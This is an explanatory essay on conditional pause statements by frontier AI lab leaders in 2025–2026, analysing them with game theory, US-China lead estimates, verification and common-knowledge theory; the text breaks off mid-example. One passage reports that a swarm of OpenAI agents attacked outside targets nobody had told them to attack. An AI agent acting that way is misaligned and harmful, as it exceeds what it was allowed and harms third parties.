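# Do "We Would Stop If They Stopped" Statements Help End the AI Race?

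## What AI leaders have said about stopping if others stop

The few companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability are called frontier laboratories. The usual Western examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Chinese firms such as ByteDance are close behind. These companies compete for customers, researchers and money, while several of the people who run them warn that the technology could end in disaster. In 2026, some of those people began saying publicly that they would accept a slower pace, or even a halt, if their competitors did too.

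A conditional pause statement is a public statement that the speaker would slow or stop frontier AI development if named or described rivals did too. Many remarks taken for such statements concern something milder, usually pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Speakers also differ on verification, meaning any way for each party to check that the others have slowed or stopped.

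### The demand in London and the answer at Davos

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square, London, days after another activist, Guido Reichstadter, began one outside Anthropic in San Francisco (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Trazzi's statement. In it, he asks Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if all its major competitors agreed to halt too. He was asking for much less than the signatories of a 2023 open letter, who asked every laboratory to pause for six months.

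Trazzi's wording shifted over the following days. In an open letter quoted by Dazed, the other companies were those "in the West and China". In an essay for Business Insider (2025), he asked Hassabis to commit "not to release another frontier model", a weaker request because a company can keep training models in private without releasing them.

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every large competitor in any country were ready to pause too. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long wanted an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best minds would take the final steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities). A halt by one company, one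 nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", he said, at least on some minimum standards, and international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". The date comes from Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

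Chang supplied the hypothetical and asked Hassabis what he would advocate. He never said what DeepMind would do. Advocates of AI safety still applauded him. Wright was less enthusiastic and called his answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree any time soon.

That same week, Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript of the panel, Hassabis suggested that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would need coordination. Amodei, who expects AGI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an "enforceable agreement" with them would be very hard to reach. He proposed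 instead to stop selling advanced chips to China, so that a slowdown would not need China's consent. The competition would then be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

### The marches and Anthropic's sentence

Campaigners took up both remarks. On 21 March 2026 a group marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), had one demand, that every chief executive "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same". They said Hassabis's Davos answer was what they had sought from DeepMind the previous September, and they now wanted the same from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. They also complained that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. The local news site SFist wrote that the plan would need all the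 Chinese companies to agree, "and that seems impossible".

The closest an AI laboratory has come to saying it would stop if others did was on 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. Near the end, they wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and that Anthropic would help build systems that let developers confirm that others had stopped. If those systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier also held back "in a verifiable manner", they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

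Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause is a long way off. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever quietly continues while the others pause could take the lead. A credible pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who adjudicates. They noted that the world has built verification regimes before, including for nuclear missiles, but that doing so took decades. They wrote that Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is.

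Four days later OpenAI was vaguer on the same subject. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They named no rival whose restraint would trigger OpenAI's own, and the first goal they listed for the company was an automated AI researcher.

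Readers disagreed about what Anthropic's June text was worth. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, told its followers not to take "deliberately vague statements as wins". The writer Robin Sloan took a kinder view after he joined a second march, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, on 11 July. By then the marchers' demand had gained the word "credibly". Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, recorded it as a demand that each company commit to a pause if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". He thought that Anthropic's text had a few extra clauses but the same spirit. He may be right, but the marchers wanted a commitment, and Anthropic had said what it expected to do. Later that month laboratory employees published an open letter that also asked for tools to verify a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported.

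### September: pacing instead of pausing

On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's policy position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". He also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and did not make this conditional on rivals doing the same.

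The exchange that drew the most attention came three days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, since the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend). Now, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

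Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each frontier company would embed outside evaluators in its offices and give them the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what others did, and Amodei described them as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also warned, in a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

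According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman agreed ninety minutes later "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said that evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

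None of the three who endorsed Amodei said what he would do if the others stopped. Altman came closest to explaining what he meant on 14 September. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that he said pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", partly because of the cost of safety work. He wanted government help with international coordination, but thought developers should first take the steps they could take alone. This position is stronger than a conditional pause in that it does not depend on what others do, but it promises much less restraint. President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

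### "Infeasible and undesirable"

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that included speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He wrote that he still regarded stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

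This does not strictly contradict the June sentence. Anthropic had predicted what it would do in a hypothetical situation, and someone can stand by that prediction while thinking the situation is out of reach. Anthropic had also written "slow down or temporarily pause", so it could keep its word by slowing down, which Amodei still favours. And if he had in mind an end to AI development, that goes further than a short pause in frontier work.

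Amodei's word "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the June essay. His worry about authoritarian states would not apply to a pause that covered them and that everyone could verify, which is the case the June sentence describes, but his other two reasons still would. If he thinks even that pause would be a mistake, it is difficult to see why Anthropic would join one, whatever Favaro and Clark expected in June. If he meant only a pause that China ignores, there is no conflict, but he did not write that. "Infeasible" also goes further than Favaro and Clark, who described a verified pause as very hard but not necessarily impossible in principle. "Continue to think" suggests he already held this view in June. The plainest reading is that Anthropic's chief executive is less keen on a pause than the June essay made the company sound, and a rival trying to work out what Anthropic would do has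 reason to give his view more weight than the essay.

### How the statements compare

| Statement | Who else must hold back | What slows or stops | Verification | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's demand, September 2025 | All other major AI companies | Frontier development (in one version, releases) | Not mentioned | Asks for a promise |
| Hassabis, 20 January 2026 | All big AI companies, and the whole world on minimum standards | Development of bigger models | Not mentioned | Favours |
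| Amodei, January 2026 | Geopolitical adversaries, unless chip controls hold them back | The pace of development | An agreement that someone can enforce | Favours |
| Marchers' demand, March and July 2026 | Every other major laboratory | Frontier development | "Credibly", from July | Ask for a promise |
| Anthropic, 4 June 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Frontier development, by slowing or a temporary pause | Required, and the systems must exist first | Predicts |
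| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Nobody for the evaluators; other companies and governments for the rest | The pace, but not training itself | Embedded evaluators | Promises the evaluators, favours the rest |
| Altman, 12 and 14 September 2026 | Nobody, for a company's own first steps | The pace | Monitoring and shared standards | Favours |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Nobody | Development, if he lost faith in safe AI | Not mentioned | Rejects a pause now, but says Anthropic would stop in that case |

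The marchers asked for a promise to stop if the others stop, but no executive gives one in these statements. Hassabis favoured such a pause, and Anthropic predicted that it would take part. The firm commitments, Amodei's on evaluators and Lehane's on systems that OpenAI cannot safeguard, do not depend on what rivals do. The statements also differ on what a pause would cover. Hassabis was answering a question about bigger models, Anthropic wrote about frontier development as a whole, and by September most of the discussion was about the pace of development.

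### The argument for making such statements

Supporters nevertheless think that statements like these can slow the race. Set out in steps, their case runs as follows.

1. The people who lead frontier laboratories prefer joint restraint to racing.
2. Each of them underestimates how strongly the others share that preference.
3. Public statements correct this error. Because everyone hears them, and knows that everyone else has heard them, they also turn the preference into common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
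4. The statements mark out an arrangement, "we stop if you all stop", on which a later agreement could settle.
5. So the statements reduce racing.

This numbered version is reconstructed from several writers. Trazzi's essay for Business Insider went almost directly from the first step to the conclusion: if the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all commit, "real restraint becomes possible". *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, published in the newsletter Transformer and written in the week of Davos, makes the claim about preferences. Shakeel Hashim thought the executives would each like to slow down but would not do it alone, and he concluded that they needed governments to step in. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace asked why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all warn of huge risks, could not simply talk, agree to pause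 together and work out how to police the agreement, if need be by calling the leader of China. She suspected that they were not trying very hard.

Nobody in these passages argues that the executives misjudge one another. Hashim describes executives who have no enforcer, and Grace describes executives who aren't making enough effort. Correcting a false belief would solve neither problem. Amodei's confidence at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out doesn't suggest much misunderstanding between them either. The claim in step 2 therefore needs separate evidence. If that claim is false, the statements have no mistaken belief to correct, and the case for them has to rest on what common knowledge and a ready-made arrangement can do on their own.

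The standard objection is that these statements are cheap talk, meaning they require no sacrifice, bind no one and cannot be checked. An executive who wants a pause and one who intends to race to the end can both say "I would stop if everyone else did", because neither expects to have to follow through. The statement therefore doesn't help a rival tell them apart.

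## What a willingness to stop if others stop amounts to

The cheap-talk objection concerns whether an executive means what he says, but even a sincere executive may have said less than his listeners think. "I would favour a pause in which everyone stopped" is a claim about which outcome he prefers, but listeners may hear it as "I would stop if the others stopped", which is a claim about what he would do. He can honestly favour a joint pause and still plan to keep going after every rival has stopped.

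### Two games that differ in one number

In this example, two companies each choose whether to stop or race. The table shows one company's payoffs, in arbitrary units where more is better, and the other company faces the same payoffs. The game theorist Robert Aumann used the payoffs in the assurance column to question what messages between players can achieve.

| This company | Its rival | Payoff in an assurance game | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
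|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 9 | 9 |
| Races | Stops | 8 | 10 |
| Races | Races | 7 | 7 |
| Stops | Races | 0 | 0 |

In both games, each company gets 9 if both stop and 7 if both race, so a company in either game can truthfully say that it would favour a pause in which everyone stopped. The games differ once the rival has actually stopped. In the assurance game, a company gets 9 for stopping too and 8 for racing on, so it stops. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 10 for racing on, so it races. If the rival races, racing is also better than stopping, 7 against 0. Racing is therefore the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the rival does (game theorists call such a choice dominant), and two companies that both want a joint pause end up in a joint race.

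"I would stop if they stopped" is therefore true only in the assurance game, where racing alone is worth 8 rather than 10. It means that the speaker would not exploit a rival's restraint. Someone who says he wishes everyone would slow down is comparing the 9 with the 7, so racing alone could still be worth either 8 or 10 to him.

### How sure a company has to be

Even in an assurance game a company may race, because stopping alone is its worst outcome. Let p be the probability that its rival stops. Stopping yields 9 if the rival stops and 0 otherwise, an average of 9p. Racing yields 8 if the rival stops and 7 otherwise, an average of 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Stopping has the higher average only when 9p exceeds 7 + p, so p must be more than 7/8, or 87.5%. A company that was 80% sure its rival would stop would expect 7.2 from stopping and 7.8 from racing, so it would race. In the prisoner's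 dilemma, p would have to exceed 7/6, which is impossible, so a company would race however much it trusted its rival.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the general rule behind this sum. It covers whether competing companies would keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. A pause requires more than that, but the reasoning carries over. The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a high value for joint cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a bad enough outcome when nobody cooperates. A public statement can raise confidence directly. The other four are payoffs, which an announcement changes only if it alters what companies believe about the stakes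 or gives the speaker something to lose by backing out. This is why Askell, Brundage and Hadfield considered the assurance game easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but extra confidence solves only the assurance game.

The more rivals a company has, the more likely each one must be to stop. Suppose that a company has four rivals who decide independently, and that one who races is enough to produce the bad outcome. If each stops with probability p, the chance that all four stop is p⁴, which has to exceed 7/8, so each must be about 97% likely to stop. If each were 90% likely, the chance of all four stopping would be only 66%. Much of this increase in the required probability comes from assuming independence. If the four would all stop or all race, perhaps because a single agreement binds them from the same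 date, a 7/8 chance that they stop is enough.

### What the statements claim by this test

At Davos, Hassabis said only that he favoured a joint pause, which a chief executive could truthfully say in either game. He also said that a halt by one company or one country would be no use. Rivals can infer from this that he thinks stopping alone is bad for whoever stops, but that is also true in both games.

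Anthropic's June essay contains both claims. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes the company as writing that slowing down to gain time "would likely be a good thing", which only favours a slowdown. The company's prediction that it would slow down or pause if others verifiably did goes further, because it is a claim to be in an assurance game.

But the sentence assumes verification. A company willing to race in secret while its rivals stood still could write the same sentence in good faith, as long as it assumed that inspectors would watch it too and that racing in secret would no longer work. So the sentence is some evidence that Anthropic would keep to a pause that everyone could check, but much weaker evidence about what the company would do today, when nobody can check.

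Amodei's later description of a pause as "undesirable" may not fit in either column. If he meant that even a verified pause by everyone would be undesirable, he would rather everyone race than everyone pause.

### Which game the AI race resembles

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

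When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, n teams settle at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams settle at one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams settle at one fifth, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If enmity falls to one half (e = 0.5), two teams settle at full safety.

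Teams in this model can't pause, but it does show when a team would exploit a careful rival. If two fully hostile teams, again with μ = 1, both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one of them then cuts its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning rises to two thirds and its expected payoff to 0.54. Once both have cut safety to the point where neither gains by cutting further, each expects only 0.25, which is the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma. With enmity at one half, a team no longer gains by cutting safety against a careful rival.

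So the answer may differ from one pair of rivals to the next. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that was close to success (quoted in Askell et al.), which was a claim of low enmity towards careful competitors. Amodei was confident at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out, but in November he wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If those remarks reflect how he ranks the outcomes, he has little reason to exploit Hassabis's restraint and a strong reason to exploit China's. The 2013 model can't represent this difference because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity.

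Whether an executive would stop also depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 12 if the AI does what its makers intend and nothing if it does not. An executive who puts the chance of failure at one in six values racing alone at 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. One who puts it at one in three values it at 8, which makes it an assurance game. (More danger would also lower the payoff to a joint race, making stopping more attractive still.) This gives some reason to believe executives who warn of catastrophe when they say they would stop. But the choice depends on how risky each thinks his own company's AI would be. Amodei wrote in November that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". A leader who trusts himself to make those choices, but doubts that his rivals will, has a motive to keep racing after they stop.

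Askell and her co-authors give a reason for hope that isn't in the table. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, and one that exploits a rival today can expect retaliation later, so a prisoner's dilemma between them can come to resemble an assurance game. They note that this fails if AI progresses so fast that the contest is more like a single round. Anyone who thinks a few months' head start on self-improving AI would decide the race sees it as a single round.

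### What slowing down would cost in lead

What a company or country gains or loses by stopping alone depends on how far ahead it is. In the 2013 model, when every team knows every other's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity (up to full safety), so a longer lead allows more caution.

American companies do not have a long lead. Amodei thinks they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk of how an American slowdown would affect the gap gives a similar figure for China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, measured by public release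 dates. ChinaTalk's estimate adds two months because American laboratories often hold back their best models.

The gap would be wider if Chinese laboratories did not learn from American ones. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the think tank IFP, which is based on computing power. The top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies also save money by copying methods that American companies have already shown to work, and by buying the same training data later at a lower price.

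So when the leader slows down, its followers do too. If these methods put Chinese laboratories about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American laboratories hold each new model back for six months longer, the Chinese lose about six months of fresh models to learn from and the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more. But each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so even a large cut would set American laboratories back less than it seems. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

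These figures are rough, and the argument is about slowing down rather than stopping. If American companies halted for long enough, Chinese companies would catch up and then keep advancing, though more slowly. The argument is also weaker if American companies block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data its rivals harvest by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese laboratories would no longer be learning from American models, so they would lose less if those models stopped improving.

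A little evidence comes from restraint that a company has actually tried. Amodei wrote in October that by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Nobody outside the company can check his estimate. In November, Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

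Those steps were easy to take partly because they change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effect with a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would put it off by about two months. Lifland thinks a delay of many years is needed, and that the United States therefore needs a deal with China. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than the lead he believes America has, though by ChinaTalk's reasoning a year's slowdown would shrink that lead by less than a year.

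Lifland would have America pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China raced regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan treats stopping alone as a temporary loss, which lowers the confidence a company needs that others will stop. In the assurance game, if a company could restart before it had lost much, so that stopping alone was worth 6 instead of 0, the confidence it needed would fall from 7/8 to 1/2.

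### What verification changes

Verification changes the same entry, and also lowers the reward for racing alone. If inspectors in the prisoner's dilemma catch a secret racer early with probability v, after which everyone races and gets 7, a company that cheats while its rival stops expects 10 − 3v. That is less than the 9 it would get by stopping once v is above one third, so the game becomes an assurance game. A company that stops while its rival cheats also does better, since it expects 7v instead of nothing. If inspectors catch half of cheats, a company still has to be 87.5% sure that its rival will stop before stopping is the better choice. If they catch nine in ten, it needs to be only about 29% sure.

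The calculation assumes that inspectors catch cheating before the cheater gains anything, which is hard to do when leads last only a few months. A secret training run that went undetected for six months could erase most of the American lead over China, and Favaro and Clark had already conceded that such runs are easy to hide. Embedded evaluators would help only inside the companies that admit them.

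Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities, whether a team's own or its rivals', makes the race more dangerous. In their example of two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the teams learn how capable they are. A team has more reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close. Askell and colleagues expected openness to help, particularly if companies open up gradually, because it reduces the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated. The two claims concern different information. A company needs to know that its rival has stopped, but may be better off not knowing how close the rival was to overtaking it. An inspector with an employee's access would learn both, so the effect of inspection depends a good deal on what the inspector passes on.

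### One unwilling rival

Companies also value these outcomes differently. A joint pause keeps companies in their current order, which suits the leader better than a company in fourth place that expects to catch up. If the fourth-place company values a joint pause at 6 and a joint race at 7, it will race even if it is certain that everyone else would stop.

Doubt about one rival is enough to keep all five companies racing. If a company is certain that three rivals will stop and gives the fourth even odds, the chance that all four stop is one half, well short of the 7/8 it needs, so it races. The three willing rivals do the same sum and race too. Four of the five would have kept to a pause, but learning this about one another does not help them, because their doubt is about the fifth. The blogger at Tech Trenches had this in mind when he called Anthropic's June sentence "a pledge that never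 has to be kept", arguing that one rival would never stop. Even a company that cared only about safety might refuse to stop without the last rival. CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reported Anthropic's warning that a poorly coordinated slowdown could leave the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on.

Much then depends on which developers must agree. Hassabis's condition was that the whole world agree, at least on minimum standards, which gives every developer a veto. Anthropic's covered only developers at or near the frontier. Leaving out one of four rivals hardly lowers the confidence a company needs in each of the others, from about 97% to 96%, but leaving out an unwilling rival removes its veto. Leaving a rival out is safe only while it stays too far behind to win, and on ChinaTalk's figures the Chinese laboratories are less than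 a year behind.

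## Common knowledge and how a public statement creates it

Two companies can end up racing even when neither has much doubt about what the other wants. In the assurance game with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, a company should stop only if it is more than 7/8 sure that its rival will. Suppose company A would stop if company B did, and is 95% sure that B would stop if A did. But A also thinks B is only 80% sure that A is willing.

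An 80% chance that A is willing to stop is too low for B, so A expects B to race and races too. If B is in fact willing, both laboratories get 7 when they would rather have stopped and got 9 each. A races even if it is confident that B wants to stop, and even if it has misjudged how sure B is of A. If B is really 95% sure that A is willing, and assumes that A knows this, B will stop alone and get 0, while A, still expecting B to race, gets 8.

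A public statement by A has to change several beliefs here. If it raised B's estimate of A's willingness from 80% to 85%, B still wouldn't stop, because the estimate would be below 7/8. If it raised the estimate to 95%, B would have reason to stop only if it expected A to stop as well, and A won't stop until it thinks the statement has persuaded B. Since A is only 95% sure that B is willing, it needs to be more than 92% sure that the statement has persuaded B, because the product of the two probabilities must exceed 7/8. B then has to believe that A is this sure, and so on.

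The words "I would stop if you did" also don't convey A's confidence in B. If B doesn't know about A's 95%, it may fear that A, though willing to stop, will race because it doubts B. When Amodei said at Davos that he was "very confident" he and Hassabis could work things out, he expressed that confidence too, at least for the two of them.

### Mutual and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between mutual and common knowledge with a class whose instructor will be late. If every student knows this, it is mutual knowledge, even if each believes that nobody else knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, each student knows that the others know it, that the others know he knows it, and so on. Let K¹ stand for "everyone in the group knows the fact", K² for "everyone knows K¹", K³ for "everyone knows K²", and so on. The fact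 is common knowledge when every statement in this series is true.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). For him, a fact is common knowledge in a group if some event provides a basis for it. Everyone must know that the event happened, and anyone who knows this must be able to conclude both that everyone knows it and that the fact is true. The members of the group must also reason alike and know that they do. It then follows that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, even if nobody works through the series.

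*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically. In its model, each person cannot tell certain situations apart. A chain starts at the actual situation, moves to any situation that someone in the group could mistake for it, then to any that someone could mistake for that one, and so on. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that such a chain can reach.

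Aumann used this to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates of some event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Hassabis and Amodei publicly disagree about when AGI will arrive. If both reason as Aumann assumed, either they started from different probabilities or their actual estimates are not common knowledge between them, even if their public statements are.

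An announcement can matter even when everybody already knows its content. In a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not his own, so both know that somebody is messy, but neither knows that the other knows. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones clean up. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then realises that the other must have seen a messy face, which can only be his own, and both reach for a napkin at the second ring. Similarly, an executive who publicly says what his rivals have long suspected may change what they can expect of one another.

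### Why Chwe distinguishes public events from messages

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) applies this idea from logic to politics, advertising and religion. It focuses on coordination problems, in which each person wants to join in only if enough others do. A protest is one example, since a large crowd makes arrests less likely. Receiving the message "let's all go" is not enough to bring anyone out, because each person must also know that the others received it, and that the others know everyone received it.

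His main example is two colleagues who get separated on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts an invitation to join her for a drink. Each colleague would like to go, but only with the other. If one of them can't see whether the other heard, he stays on the bus. He also stays on if he sees the other look up but isn't sure the other saw him. So they both ride home, even though both heard the invitation and would like to accept it.

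Chwe thinks that ceremonies, rallies and big broadcasts are good at creating common knowledge, because a person who attends one can see that everyone else is attending too. People sitting in an inward-facing circle can see whether the others are paying attention. Some products become more attractive as they become more popular, and their advertisers pay extra per viewer to appear on popular programmes, whose viewers know that many others are watching. Chwe makes the same point about marriage in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*: "You'd never have a wedding by just sending a fax to everybody."

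### Why twenty confirmed messages can be worse than one

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that when the sender of a private message can't be sure it arrived, asking for a reply may not help. He used an example called the electronic mail game. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two friends are trying to meet at a restaurant, but the game also applies to the two laboratories.

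Suppose that B is willing to stop, that A knows this, and that B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is willing too. If A is willing, its computer sends B an email. Every email that arrives triggers an automatic reply, and each message has a 5% chance of getting lost. On average, the computers send twenty messages, the last of which is lost.

If B receives nothing, then either A is unwilling (a 20% chance) or A is willing and its message was lost (5% of 80%, or 4%). So B thinks A is probably unwilling, and races. If A has sent its e-mail and received no reply, then either its message was lost (a 5% chance) or the message arrived and B's reply was lost (4.75%). A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B received nothing and is racing. The chance that B will stop is at most 49%, well below 7/8, so A races.

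If B has sent a reply and heard nothing further, it reasons the same way about A. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so both laboratories race however many messages get through. In Aumann's terms, if A's first e-mail fails, B could think A is unwilling. If B's first reply fails, A could think its own e-mail failed, and so on up the sequence. These possible mistakes form a chain that always leads back to an unwilling A.

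Rubinstein himself found this counterintuitive, because he thought someone who had seen seventeen messages arrive would surely go ahead. The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson later showed that if sending messages or attending to them takes effort, people don't get into such long exchanges.

In a reply also published in 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet relaxed the requirement of certainty. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it is at least p likely (say, 90%), everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. If p is high enough for the payoffs at stake, willing players can coordinate almost as if they had common knowledge.

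Without the automatic replies, A sends one e-mail with a 95% chance of arriving. If B gets it, B knows that A is willing, and A is 95% sure that B got it. Each side's confidence exceeds 7/8, so each can sensibly stop if it expects the other to act on the message. Even if A is only 95% sure that B is willing, and B knows that A is this confident, the chance that B is willing and got the e-mail is about 90%, which is still enough. One fairly reliable message therefore works better than a chain of confirmations averaging twenty messages, because neither side is waiting for a reply whose absence would cause alarm.

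This weaker standard matters because full common knowledge may be impossible. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people never have it, even about something in plain view, because neither observer can be sure exactly how the thing looks to the other.

The formal results don't show that a statement must be public, since two companies could create common knowledge over a reliable telephone line. They also don't show that companies willing to stop will do so. Even if it were common knowledge that both companies preferred a joint pause, racing would still be the best choice for each if it expected the other to race.

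### What the experiments found

Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes a test of whether people care about these differences, published in 2014 by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. The experimenters had the partners learn the payoffs separately, from a messenger who informed them both, or from a loudspeaker broadcast. More participants risked working together after the broadcast than in either of the other conditions.

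Related experiments asked people to imagine a stag hunt, in which two hunters who can't talk must each choose between hunting large prey together and small prey alone. More participants chose the joint hunt when a public smoke signal announced the large prey than when the news came through a series of one-way messages.

These results leave open how publicity works. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any idea of what other corals know. People might likewise respond to a smoke signal without considering what others know. To find out, the researchers asked 60 people to read stories about two acquaintances, Edward and Sally. After each story, participants rated how confident they were that Edward was thinking various things.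 In one story, a car crashes in front of Edward and Sally while they are watering their garden.

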